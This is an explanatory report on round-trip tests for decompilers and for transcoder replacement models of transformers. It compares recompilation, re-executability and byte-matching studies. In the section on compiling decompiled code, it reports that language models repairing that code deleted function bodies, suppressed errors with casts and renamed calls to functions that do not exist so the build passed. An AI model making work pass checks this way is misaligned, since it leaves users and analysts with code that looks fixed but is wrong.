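# Round-trip tests for decompilers and for neural-network replacement models: what a pass shows

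## The two round trips and the parts they rebuild

A decompiler turns a compiled program into source code that a person can read. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, similarly try to describe the computation a trained neural network carries out in terms a person can follow. In both fields, one way to check the description is a round trip, which means building a working system from the description, running it and comparing it with the original. For a decompiler, this involves compiling the recovered code and executing it. For a network, researchers replace one of its components with a readable substitute and measure how much the predictions change.

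### From source code to binary and back

Programmers write source code in a language such as C. A processor cannot execute C. It executes machine code, a sequence of bytes that encode very small operations: copy this number, add these two, jump to that address. A compiler translates the one into the other, and the result is a binary. Tan, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *LLM4Decompile*, break the translation into four steps. A preprocessor strips the comments and expands abbreviations, the compiler proper produces assembly (a textual notation for machine instructions), an assembler encodes the assembly as bytes, and a linker connects the function calls and writes the executable file. Going back from bytes to assembly is close to mechanical. Going back from assembly to C is the hard part, and a small function is enough to show why. This one adds up a list of prices:

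```c
int total(int *prices, int count) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < count; i++) sum += prices[i];
    return sum;
}
```

A compiler for an ordinary 64-bit Linux machine could turn it into eight instructions:

```
      xor  eax, eax
      xor  edx, edx
      jmp  L2
L1:   add  eax, [rdi + rdx*4]
      add  rdx, 1
L2:   cmp  edx, esi
      jl   L1
      ret
```

The three-letter names are registers, storage slots inside the processor. Under the Linux convention, listed in the training slides for the decompiler Ghidra, the first two integer or pointer arguments arrive in rdi and rsi. The address of the price list is therefore in rdi, and the count is in esi, the lower half of rsi. The first two lines set the sum (eax) and the index (edx) to zero. The instruction at L1 reads four bytes, starting at the list's address plus four times the index, and adds them to the sum. At L2, the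 processor compares the index with the count and returns to L1 if the index is lower.

All five names have gone, and so has the word "for". Nothing declares that rdi holds the address of a list of integers, though one instruction does use it that way. Some type information survives by accident: the instruction "jl" compares signed numbers, and for a count that could never be negative the compiler would have picked a different jump. From these scraps a decompiler might return:

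```c
int FUN_00101129(long param_1, int param_2) {
    int iVar1 = 0;
    long lVar2 = 0;
    while ((int)lVar2 < param_2) {
        iVar1 = iVar1 + *(int *)(param_1 + lVar2 * 4);
        lVar2 = lVar2 + 1;
    }
    return iVar1;
}
```

This computes the same sum, but a reader has to work out that the expression with the asterisks is a list lookup. Real output is similar. In Tan and colleagues' example, Ghidra turns the lookup num[i] into pointer arithmetic on param_2 and a pair of nested "for" loops into a "do-while" inside a "while". It also gives the function the return type undefined4, which is a placeholder for four bytes of unknown type and is not part of standard C.

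Larger programs lose more when compiled. *Behavioral Containment* (2026) explains that the named fields of a data structure become constant memory offsets, that vendors commonly strip the names of internal functions before shipping, and that a compiler may copy the body of one function into another, so one function in the binary can hold code from several in the source. Optimisation can also make the code much longer. In *SLaDe*, Armengol-Estapé, Woodruff and colleagues (2023) used the GCC compiler at a high optimisation setting to compile a short function that adds a constant to an array, and got 55 lines of assembly with several loops.

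Decompilation also has no unique correct answer. *DIRE* (Lacomis, Yin and colleagues, 2019) shows a "for" loop and a "while" loop, with different variable names, that compile to identical assembly, so no decompiler can determine which one the programmer wrote. *DeCompCert* (Priya, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats any decompilation as a representative of a class of possible sources. Resemblance to the original source is therefore a poor test of correctness, and tests have to compare what the code does when it runs.

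Conventional decompilers usually work in the stages described by Lacomis and colleagues. A disassembler produces assembly, a lifter rewrites it in a processor-independent notation, a series of analyses recovers variables, types, functions and control flow, and a code generator prints the result. Many of these analyses are guesses. When Ghidra has no stored record of a function's arguments and return type, it applies local heuristics, and according to its slides it can give two calls to the same function different signatures, even within one caller. Abusabha and Hwang (2026), in *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*, trace decompilers to Maurice Halstead's work in the 1960s and the staged design to Cristina Cifuentes in the 1990s. In 2018 Katz and colleagues treated decompilation as translation by a neural network, and large language models now do much of this work.

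### The parts of a language model

A neural network's behaviour comes from its parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers that a training procedure adjusted. Nobody wrote them by hand, so there was never any source code to lose.

The networks in this report are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, lets one token position draw information from earlier positions. The second, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each neuron, such as setting negative values to zero, and multiplies the result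 by a second matrix to return to the original length.

Neither part overwrites the vector. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, a layer computes

mid = pre + attention(pre)

next = mid + MLP(mid)

where "pre" is the vector that enters the layer, and attention also reads the vectors at earlier positions. The running total is the residual stream. Because every component only adds a term to it, an experimenter can take out the term that one MLP contributes and add a different one, while the code for the rest of the network stays as it was.

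After its last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The standard score for these predictions is cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large body of text and measured in nats. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half scores 0.69 nats on it, and one that gives it a probability of one tenth scores 2.30. Small differences matter, since a rise of 0.1 nats means the geometric mean probability of the right token has fallen by about 10%.

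MLP layers are the hard part to interpret because many of their neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) cites a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to a model having to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. Researchers therefore train a second, wider set of units to express the same information, with a penalty that keeps all but a few of them at zero on any given token. These units are called features, and a person can often say what one of them responds to. Dunefsky and colleagues found one in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, that responds most strongly to the fragments "kowski", "owsky" and "chenko", and interpreted it as a detector of mostly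 Polish surnames.

The first such tools, sparse autoencoders, re-describe the vector at one point in the network. They leave the MLP in place, so tracing how a feature before the layer affects a feature after it means going through many neurons, and the result holds only for the input being traced. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP layer with a wide, sparsely active layer that learns to predict the MLP's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which covers all the MLP layers, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing all the MLP layers with transcoder outputs produces a replacement model.

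Researchers now dispute whether these substitutes are needed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition and could study the network directly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output rather than what activates them, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the number of neurons a model needs per token grows with its size, about twentyfold between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models. Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed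 the replacement model in *Circuit Tracing*, has moved its main effort away from complete decomposition, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

If the critics are right, transcoders may turn out to be unnecessary, but researchers would probably still use the same kind of test. To decide how many neurons matter, inneratom-ai kept the most active ones on each token, set the rest to zero and checked that the loss rose by no more than 2.9%. This also compares a simplified network with the full one.

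### One procedure, and where the comparison comes from

The table below compares the two tests. In the right-hand column, the forward pass is the computation from input tokens to prediction, and splicing means putting a substitute into it.

| Step | Decompiler | Transcoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recover a description | Produce C code from the binary | Train sparse features to stand for an MLP layer |
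| Rebuild | Compile the C code | Splice the transcoder into the forward pass |
| Run both versions | Execute both programs on the same test inputs | Run both networks on the same text |
| Compare | Outputs | Next-token loss, or the predicted tokens |

Interpretability researchers drew the parallel themselves. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage and colleagues hoped to reverse engineer transformers much as a programmer might turn a binary into readable source code (quoted in testingthewaters, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, 2026). Chris Olah's informal essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022) gives the fullest version. Olah matches a network's parameters with the program binary, its architecture with the processor that runs the binary, its activations (the values the network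 computes on a given input) with the program's memory, and a neuron or feature direction with a variable.

The essay's main argument follows from the last pairing. Nobody can understand a program by listing its response to every input, because there are far too many inputs. Reverse engineers can understand it because code describes all those responses compactly, and because they can divide memory into variables and work out what each one stands for. An instruction that adds 5 to x means nothing to a reader who does not know what x is. Olah concludes that finding the network's equivalent of variables is arguably the central task of interpretability. Transcoder features are one attempt to find them.

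The analogy weakens at the first row of the table. A conventional decompiler derives its output from the binary, so each line corresponds to particular instructions. Where the analysis fails, placeholder types and raw offsets tend to keep the gap visible, as *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) points out. A transcoder is trained to imitate a layer's outputs without using the layer's weights, so a close match on similar text shows mainly that the training worked. Neural decompilers fall somewhere between the two. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of assembly and C, using the same cross-entropy loss that is used to score language models. It writes C that is likely given the assembly, but it still reads the particular binary it is decompiling.

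### Three levels of agreement

"The rebuilt version matches the original" can mean at least three things.

A test directly measures *behavioural agreement*, which means that the original and the substitute give the same outputs on the inputs run. For programs, the outputs on each input usually either match or don't, but for networks agreement is a matter of degree. A substitute nearly always shifts the network's probabilities a little, so researchers have to decide how large a rise in loss they will accept.

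*Same outputs on all inputs.* *Decompile-Bench* (Tan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) defines re-executability as identical outputs from the source function and the decompiled function for every possible input, then approximates it with a finite set of tests. The price example shows how the definition and the approximation can differ. Suppose a decompiler had declared param_2 as an unsigned number, one that cannot be negative. Every test with a real list of prices would pass. But with a count of −1, the original returns 0, while the copy treats −1 as 4,294,967,295 and reads past the end of the list.

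Armengol-Estapé and colleagues note that agreement on all inputs is undecidable in general when the set of inputs is infinite, so no procedure can settle it for every pair of programs. Proofs are possible in restricted settings. Priya and colleagues built a decompiler for the output of one compiler, CompCert, which has its own proof of correctness. Whenever their tool accepts a reconstruction, a machine-checked theorem guarantees that the assembly matches every well-defined behaviour of the recovered C. A language model with a fixed maximum prompt length has finitely many inputs, but too many to test them all, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 prompts of a thousand tokens each.

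*Same intermediate steps.* A version of the price function that adds the list from last to first returns the same sum for every list, but its running total passes through different values. This is harmless if someone only wants the sum, but it matters a great deal if they are reading the substitute to learn how the original works, which is the whole purpose of a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues add corrections to their replacement model until it reproduces the original's outputs exactly on a chosen prompt, but they still caution that the two may use different mechanisms. They call this third kind of agreement mechanistic faithfulness, and they test for it by changing internal values in both models and comparing the effects. It is a separate question from how many inputs the comparison covers, since two systems can share their steps on one prompt and differ on the next.

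Checking that decompiled code compiles to exactly the bytes of the original binary settles all three together, because identical machine code takes identical steps on every input. Abusabha and Hwang describe a system in which analysts revise decompiled code until it passes this check. A transcoder can't be checked this way because it has different weights and many more units than the layer it replaces.

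## Compiling the decompiled code again

Decompiled code has to compile before anyone can run it. Recompilability is the share of a decompiler's output for which a compiler produces a binary instead of stopping with an error. Three recent studies put Ghidra's rate at 0%, 41.3% and 65.5%. The researchers gave the compiler different things along with Ghidra's output, and one group had a language model rewrite the output first.

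### From decompiled text to a linked program

A decompiled function rarely compiles on its own, because it refers to things that the program defines elsewhere. The function below returns one price from a list, and uses a global variable to check that the index is not too high:

```c
int price_count = 12;

int price_at(int *prices, int index) {
    if (index >= price_count) return -1;
    return prices[index];
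}
```

In the binary, price_count is four bytes at some address. A decompiler has only the address to go on, and Ghidra would build a name from it:

```c
int FUN_00101160(int *param_1, int param_2) {
    if (param_2 >= DAT_00104010) return -1;
    return param_1[param_2];
}
```

The logic is right, but the compiler stops at the "if" because nothing declares DAT_00104010. Adding the line "extern int DAT_00104010;", which means that another file defines the variable, lets the function compile. The linker still cannot produce an executable until some file defines the variable, and the program behaves like the original only if that file sets it to 12.

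In *DecompileBench*, Gao, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on 23,400 functions from 130 open-source programs. For each function, a tool called clang-extract copied out the source code with the declarations it depends on, such as macros and the signatures of the functions it calls. The team compiled this excerpt into a shared library, decompiled the library, put the extracted declarations back in front of the result and compiled it again. They turned off inlining so that the compiler would not merge one function into another. They also wrote scripts to delete text that would always break the build, such as the "__pure" marker that the decompiler Binary Ninja adds to some functions. A shared library may refer to names that other files define, so the missing definition in the price example would not count as a failure here.

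With this help, code from Hex-Rays, the commercial decompiler in the IDA Pro disassembler, recompiled for 70.6% of functions when the original build used no optimisation and for 51.3% at the setting -O3. Its average over five settings was 58.3%. The best open-source tool, Ghidra, reached 41.3%.

Some failures occurred because a decompiler defined something that was already defined in the extracted headers, which had been added to help the code compile. Other failures were specific to language models, which included header files that did not exist and made up types. LLM4Decompile, a model trained for decompilation, produced about 10,000 errors from missing or unresolved types, compared with 16 for Hex-Rays.

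### Why the published rates differ

An analyst with only a binary has no original headers to paste in. *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* (Yoda, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to that situation. The team compiled 318 programs from OpenWrt, an open-source system for routers, and collected 19,625 decompiled versions from Ghidra and four language models. Only 2,736 of these (13.9%) compiled into an executable. The rate was about 18% each for ChatGPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. For LLM4Decompile it was 0.9%, compared with 26.4% on the single functions of DecompileBench.

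None of Ghidra's 213 outputs compiled. Yoda and colleagues explain that Ghidra reconstructs one function at a time and does not supply the libraries that an executable needs. Every output therefore failed because it lacked something Ghidra never tries to provide, so the 0% rate is almost no evidence of how well Ghidra recovers a function. Yoda and colleagues leave Ghidra out of one of their analyses for this reason.

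The highest of Ghidra's three rates comes from the DeBench benchmark, which Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH*. They wrote 240 small test functions, grouped them into eight source files and compiled each file with every combination of two compilers, five optimisation settings, debugging information on or off, and four processor types, producing 640 binaries. A language model then had up to 50 attempts to repair each decompiled program.

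| Study | What has to build | Outside help | Ghidra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | One function, as a shared library | Declarations from the original source, scripted clean-up | 41.3% |
| Yoda and colleagues | A whole program, as an executable | None described | 0% |
| Liu and colleagues | A program of about 30 test functions, as an executable | Up to 50 rounds of repair by a language model | 65.5% |

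The size of the unit matters even when the other conditions are similar. In *DecLLM*, Wong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried Hex-Rays on 300 whole programs averaging 113 lines. Even after they supplied headers from the original source and cleaned up the output with fixed rules, only 8% of the programs compiled and passed their tests. Compilation was probably the main obstacle, since in a pilot study on 100 other programs, only 9 compiled and all 9 worked.

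Some of the drop from 58.3% to 8% occurs because one error anywhere stops the whole build. If each function had an independent 58.3% chance of compiling, a program with five functions would compile with probability 0.583⁵, or about 7%. Real errors are not independent, since one badly recovered type can break several functions, and the two sets of programs differ in other ways. But the rate per function and the rate per program are different quantities, even though papers give both the same name.

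### Repair budgets

DeBench repairs decompiled code in a loop. A script compiles the code, sorts the error messages by type and sends them to a language model with the faulty lines. The model edits the code and the script compiles it again. If the linker reports a missing symbol, the model can write a stub, a minimal stand-in that lets the program link. The loop ends when the program builds or after 50 rounds.

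Liu and colleagues found that, averaged over five decompilers and three repair models, 53.1% of programs compiled and linked, 10.4% compiled but did not link, and 36.4% never compiled. After round 30 of repair, each further five rounds added less than two percentage points, and a limit of 30 rounds would have changed the outcome in under 2% of cases. The programs still failing by then tended to be stuck, or to alternate between two errors because fixing one brought back the other.

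The choice of repair model affected the build rate more than the last 20 rounds did. With Qwen3.5-Plus, 62.8% of programs built, compared with 35.8% with MiniMax-M2.5. For output from the decompiler Angr, the rates were 53% and 13%. The build rate after repair therefore reflects both the decompiler and the repair model, just as the accuracy of a replacement model with error terms comes partly from those terms.

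None of the three models could repair certain losses. On 64-bit ARM processors, programs often build an address with two separate instructions. Decompilers tend to leave the pair as raw arithmetic, so the code no longer shows which variable the address belonged to. About 30% of the 64-bit ARM programs compiled but failed to link, compared with 4% to 8% on the other processors.

Once the repaired code compiles, Wong and colleagues' system, DecLLM, also runs it on test inputs with a memory checker switched on, and sends any crash or wrong output back to the language model. A program counts as a success only if it passes every supplied test, which is a much stricter standard than building. With GPT-4 as the repairer, 40% of the 300 programs succeeded after one round, 67% after five and 78.3% after fifteen.

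On the Coreutils, a set of 108 standard Unix command-line tools, GPT-4 got 76 tools to compile. Of these, 60 worked fully, 13 crashed and 3 gave wrong results. The success rate is therefore 70% if success means compiling and 56% if it means working fully.

Decompiler errors often caused the remaining failures. In one case, Hex-Rays mistook the string "-c" for an address, because its two bytes can also be read as the hexadecimal number 632D, and replaced it with a nonexistent variable. The compiler reports only that the variable is undeclared, so the model can't tell from the error that the correct repair is a two-character string.

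### What a successful build guarantees

Code that compiles has valid syntax, declares the names it uses and combines types in ways that C permits. If it also links into an executable, every function and variable it refers to is defined somewhere. None of these checks compares the code with the original binary, so an unrelated program that prints "hello" and exits would also pass them.

This leaves plenty of room for repairs that satisfy the compiler and change the program. There are two quick ways to deal with the undeclared variable in the price example. One is to delete the line that mentions it:

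```c
int FUN_00101160(int *param_1, int param_2) {
    return param_1[param_2];
}
```

The other is to define the variable without giving it a value:

```c
int DAT_00104010;

int FUN_00101160(int *param_1, int param_2) {
    if (param_2 >= DAT_00104010) return -1;
    return param_1[param_2];
}
```

Both versions compile. The first has lost its bounds check and will read past the end of the list, so a security analyst would find a vulnerability that the original doesn't have. In the second, C sets the global variable to zero, so the function returns −1 for every valid index.

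Wong and colleagues found that language models repairing decompiled code often removed parts they could not fix. DecLLM therefore checks after each failed build whether a function has lost its body, and undoes the edit if one has. It caught 696 such removals. A comparison system without the check had 1,113, and no program recovered after the model removed functions from it. The models also used type casts as a shortcut, which make the compiler treat a value as another type. These casts suppress type errors, but they caused about 80% of the memory errors that DecLLM could not repair.

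A model can also make incorrect code compile without deleting anything. In Gao and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini rewrote Hex-Rays' output, and the result recompiled slightly more often than Hex-Rays' own output at every setting with optimisation on. It achieved this partly by renaming calls. For example, it changed xmlSAX2ErrMemory to handle_xml_memory_error, a function that doesn't exist. In a shared library this produces only a warning, and the program fails when it reaches the call. When the researchers compared behaviour, GPT-4o-mini did much worse than Hex-Rays.

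Sometimes the decompiler introduces an error that the compiler doesn't detect. One of DeBench's test functions checks five signed integers in turn and returns the position of the first that is not positive. Angr recovered a tidy chain of conditions but declared all five integers as unsigned, so the code treats negative numbers as positive. The code needed only a few rounds of repair to compile, and none of them corrected the error. Ghidra's version was hard to read but correct.

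Such faults were common when Liu and colleagues ran the programs that one of their models, GLM-4.7, had repaired. Only 1.2% printed exactly what the original printed (3.4% for output from IDA Pro). This is a strict test, because each program contains about 30 test functions and a single crash can prevent all the later ones from running. Even so, only about 17% reproduced any of the original's output.

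Yoda and colleagues found that code that recompiled scored higher on "behavioural similarity" than code that did not, 0.787 against 0.728, but this gap can't show that recompilable code is more faithful. They calculated the score largely from patterns in the code, and the rules for one of its three components include a substantial penalty for failing to recompile. On the other two components, the code that recompiled scored lower. The researchers suspect that their bug patterns raise false alarms on complex code.

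Recompilability is still useful in practice because many tools for finding security flaws only work on source code that compiles. Wong and colleagues ran one of these tools, CodeQL, on recompilable code from DecLLM, and it found 69 of the 100 flaws it had found in the original source. It missed some of the others because its rules match names such as INT_MAX, which compilation had replaced with plain numbers.

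### Byte-identical recompilation

If the rebuilt machine code matches the original byte for byte, the two programs agree at all three levels, and analysts can check for a match without running either program. The rebuilt program then also has all the original's bugs and security holes, including any that no test triggers.

*Decaf* (2026) notes that the method only works with the original compiler and settings. Compilers can express the same operation correctly in many ways. GCC, for example, usually sets a register to zero with the five-byte "mov eax, 0" when optimisation is off and the two-byte "xor eax, eax" when it is on. An accurate decompilation will therefore fail the check if the analyst has the wrong compiler version or flags, so a mismatch alone doesn't show that the source is wrong. Researchers have methods for inferring the compiler from a binary, but they may not be able to obtain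 a copy of that compiler.

In *Evolving Byte-Equivalent Decompilation from "Big Code"*, from the late 2010s, Schulte, Ruchti and colleagues tried to automate the search for a match. Their program kept a population of 1,024 candidate sources, altered and recombined them using fragments of human-written code, compiled each one and favoured those whose machine code was closest to the target, ignoring padding and differences in addresses. They assumed they knew the compiler and flags. Of 19 programs of at most 88 lines, they matched 10 when the search started with Hex-Rays output and 4 when it did not. For six of the ten, the starting population already contained an exact match at the higher optimisation setting, so those needed no search.

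One near miss shows why analysts insist on matching every byte. The original program prints each of its command-line arguments. The evolved version matches at least 98% of the instructions, but it reads argument zero where the original reads argument i, so it would print the program's own name repeatedly.

Hobbyists have long sought exact matches by hand to reconstruct the lost source code of classic video games, and language-model agents have recently sped this up. In *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, Lewis at first expected little progress from relying on an agent alone. By December 2025, Lewis was running Anthropic's Claude unattended on the 1999 game Snowboard Kids 2. The agent takes one function at a time, compiles its attempts, compares them with the target and gives up if more than ten attempts bring no progress. In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation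 with Claude*, Lewis reports a small trial in which Claude Opus 4.5 matched five of seven functions that Sonnet 4.5 had failed to match. According to daily.dev's summary of that post, the total reached about 79% of functions, and three weeks of this work matched more functions than three months by hand. Lewis later made further progress by showing Claude similar functions it had already matched, as described in *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*.

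Results on a second game were lower. gambiconf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes an agent pipeline that matched 74% of the functions in a benchmark, followed by work with Claude Code that reached 51% of Klonoa: Empire of Dreams, a 2001 Game Boy Advance game with unusually large functions. The task suits agents because the comparison rejects every wrong answer, no matter how many an agent submits.

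A match does not recover the programmer's original source. In one of Schulte and colleagues' exact matches, the variables num, prev and tot became sum1, y and sum2, and a named limit became the bare number 1000000. In the near miss described above, a loop over four state names became four separate print statements because the optimiser had unrolled the loop. A C file that listed the original instructions as inline assembly would compile to the right bytes but would not make the program easier to understand. Matching projects therefore also need human judgement. Lewis, quoted in Willison's link post of the same title (2025), asks for code that a developer of the period could plausibly have written. *Matching Decompilation as a Verifier-Guided Task for Human-Centered Coding Agents* reports that project maintainers also enforce rules on style and legality.

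The guarantee also holds only for the compiler that produced the match. Schulte and colleagues' exact match declares two variables as "long int" where the original has "int". They compiled for 32-bit machines, where the two types are the same size and both sources produce the same bytes. On 64-bit Linux, a long int is twice as wide as an int, so the two sources may compile to different code. Anyone moving a matched game to a modern machine must therefore compare how the old and new binaries behave when they run.

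## Running the recompiled code against the original

Most decompiled code does not recompile to the original's bytes, so researchers run both versions and compare the results. The usual measure is re-executability, which ideally means that both versions give the same output on every possible input. In practice, Tan and colleagues' *Decompile-Bench* passes a function if its outputs match the source function's on every input in a finite test set. A decompiler's re-executability rate is the percentage of functions that pass. Some papers call this rate "I/O accuracy" or "pass rate".

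Code that does not compile fails automatically, so the pass rate cannot exceed the recompilation rate. Functions that compile but behave differently from the original are more troublesome. Harrand, Soto-Valero and colleagues (2019), in *The Strengths and Behavioral Quirks of Java Bytecode Decompilers*, call this "deceptive decompilation" because it can mislead someone reading the code to learn what the original does.

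### From whole utilities to single functions

Early decompiler research rarely ran the output. In the 1990s, Cristina Cifuentes scored decompilers by how much shorter the C code was than the assembly, so incorrect code could score well if it was short. In 2013, Schwartz, Lee and colleagues introduced the Phoenix decompiler in *Native x86 Decompilation Using Semantics-Preserving Structural Analysis and Iterative Control-Flow Structuring* and tested it on 107 programs from the Coreutils.

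Neither Phoenix nor Hex-Rays could decompile every function, so the team could not rebuild whole programs from decompiled code alone. They split each program's original source into one file per function, compiled the files separately and linked them into a working program. Then they swapped in the decompiled functions one at a time. They kept each decompiled function if the program still linked and restored the original if it didn't. On average, 82.2% of the functions in the finished programs were decompiled for Phoenix and 77.5% for Hex-Rays.

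The team then ran the Coreutils test suite on each mixed program. They used the original versions of all the other tools, since a test of "mv" may call "mkdir" to set up its files. A program had to pass every test. Schwartz and colleagues did not count individual failures because many of the tools have only one test, and they had seen programs crash on every run but fail only one test.

Phoenix produced 60 programs that passed, and Hex-Rays produced 28. But two of the 28, sha384sum and sha512sum, contained no decompiled code, so the real total was 26. Hex-Rays had run for hours on them without producing anything, and the "recompiled" versions naturally passed because they consisted entirely of original source. A pass rate for programs that mix decompiled and original code therefore means little without a count of the functions that were replaced. Phoenix does well by that measure, since its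 60 passing programs were 85.4% decompiled.

Schwartz and colleagues traced most of Phoenix's remaining errors to mistakes in recovering types. Most often, Phoenix missed a data structure on the stack, the memory that holds a function's local variables. The recompiled program then set aside no space for the structure, and any function that wrote to it overwrote other variables.

With *LLM4Decompile* in 2024, Tan and colleagues tested functions on their own. They took HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems, and translated the solutions and their tests into C. The tests are assertions, lines that stop the program if a condition is false. For the price function in the first section, one could be:

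```c
int prices[] = {3, 4, 5};
assert(total(prices, 3) == 12);
```

They compiled each solution, disassembled it and gave the assembly to the decompiler. Then they put the decompiled function into a file with the assertions, compiled the file and ran it. The function passed if the program reached the end.

Their best model, with 6.7 billion parameters, passed on 45.4% of these problems, averaged over four optimisation settings. On ExeBench, a collection of C functions from GitHub that often depend on a project's own types and functions, it passed on 18.0%. OpenAI's GPT-4o passed on 16.0% of the first set and 3.8% of the second.

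The choice of benchmark can reverse the ranking of two models. Tan and colleagues trained one version of the model on 7.2 million functions that compile but do not link, and another on 1.6 million that link into executables. The first version scored higher on the HumanEval problems (37.5% to 23.8%), but the second scored higher on ExeBench (26.7% to 6.8%), probably because it had learned what ExeBench's linked binaries look like.

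### Current rates and the tests behind them

The HumanEval problems in C, known as HumanEval-Decompile, are still a common benchmark. Zhang and Li (2026), in *CoDe-R*, compared several systems on them:

| System | No optimisation (-O0) | Heavy optimisation (-O3) | Average of four settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 10.4% | 17.8% |
| Ghidra | 33.5% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.1% | 37.2% | 44.8% |
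| LLM4Decompile, 1.3 billion parameters, rewriting Ghidra's output | 65.9% | 36.6% | 44.8% |
| CoDe-R, built on the same model | 70.7% | 40.9% | 50.0% |

CoDe-R uses a round trip to choose between two decompiled versions of each function, one of which is guided by a summary of what the function seems to be for. It compiles both and generally keeps the one whose assembly is more similar to the original's.

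These rates are comparable only within one study. Zhang and Li measured 33.5% for Ghidra on unoptimised code, while Tan and colleagues measured 13.1% in *Decompile-Bench* after translating the same 164 problems into a mixture of C and C++. The smallest LLM4Decompile model that works directly from assembly averaged 27.3% in the 2024 paper and 16.2% in *Decompile-Bench*. The difference in language may explain part of the gap.

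The tests themselves can be too easy. ExeBench labels some of its functions "simple I/O". As Hu, Wang and Leach (2026), in *Revisiting Re-executability*, explain, the tests for these functions only ever show a constant output, or an output equal to the input. Suppose every test of the function price_at from the previous section used an index past the end of the list. The correct answer would always be −1, and this decompilation would pass:

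```c
int FUN_00101160(int *param_1, int param_2) {
    return -1;
}
```

ExeBench also has "rich I/O" functions, whose tests rule out such trivial answers. But when both kinds of function are pooled into one rate, a decompiler gets the same credit for a constant as for a recovered algorithm.

Other tests are unfair to the decompiler. In *ExeBench-FHD*, Ashok, Divakaran and Balachandran (2026) found nine problems that affect how faithfully ExeBench measures a decompiler, three of which prevent a language model from recovering the C code. They put at least one of five warning flags on 38.9% of the functions. One flag marks functions that read from the data section, which holds stored values such as price_count separately from the function's own instructions. Another marks functions that mix integer and floating-point parameters. On 64-bit Linux, the two types arrive in separate sets of registers,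 so the function's own assembly does not show the order in which the programmer listed the parameters.

Ashok and colleagues added the missing information, including the data sections and the assembly of the code that calls each function. The re-executability rate of the model GPT 6 Sol then rose by up to 26.5% on functions that read stored data and by up to 19.1% on functions with mixed parameter types. The benchmark therefore probably caused some of the failures in earlier papers.

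A function may also give different outputs on two runs of the same binary, for instance because it uses random numbers. To catch such functions, *Decaf* ran every ExeBench function twice before using it.

Even well-built unit tests cover a narrow kind of code. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* notes that researchers mostly evaluate language-model decompilers on highly constrained benchmarks such as HumanEval-Decompile and ExeBench. Functions in real programs read global variables, follow pointers into large data structures and call each other, and a unit test would have to recreate all of this.

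### Swapping one function into the original program

The alternative is function substitution, which replaces only one function in the original program with its decompiled and recompiled version and then runs the whole program. Schwartz and colleagues needed the source code to build these mixed programs. Later systems swap the function in memory while the program is running.

Gao and colleagues did this in DecompileBench, which is unrelated to the similarly named *Decompile-Bench*. They took their programs from OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running it on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each program comes with a collection of starting inputs, and they chose only functions that these inputs reach.

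The swap overwrites the first instructions of the original function in memory with a jump to the decompiled version, which is compiled as a shared library. If the decompiled function calls another function in the program, the system looks up that function's address and fills it in. The rest of the program stays in place, so the new function works with the real global variables and data.

The test then runs the program twice on the starting inputs. The first run uses a version of the function compiled from the original source and inserted in the same way, so that any effect of the swap appears in both runs. The second uses the decompiled version. For every "if", "for" and "while" in the program, the test records how many times the statement ran and how often its condition was true. The decompiled function passes only if all the counts match between the two runs.

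Averaged over five optimisation settings, 41.7% of the functions from Hex-Rays passed, compared with 34.6% from GPT-4o, which had been told to rewrite Hex-Rays' output. These percentages include functions that did not compile. Dividing them by the recompilation rates shows how often code that compiled also behaved correctly:

| Decompiler | Recompiled | Matched the branch counts | Matched, as a share of recompiled |
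| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hex-Rays | 58.3% | 41.7% | 72% |
| Ghidra | 41.3% | 27.8% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 34.6% | 62% |
| LLM4Decompile | 26.4% | 16.4% | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.2% | 25.4% | 44% |

More than a quarter of the Hex-Rays functions that compiled were deceptive decompilations by this test, as were more than half of those from GPT-4o-mini. Both GPT models started from Hex-Rays' code, so their rewriting introduced more errors than it removed.

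Branch counts reflect effects that a unit test would miss. If a decompiled function corrupts a global variable and another part of the program later branches on it, the counts are likely to change. But the counts do not record values. If a decompiled version of the price function started its sum at 1 instead of 0, and the program only printed the total, every loop and condition would run as before and the function would pass with a wrong answer. Gao and colleagues mention that one could also compare printed output, local variables and the numbers on either side of each comparison.

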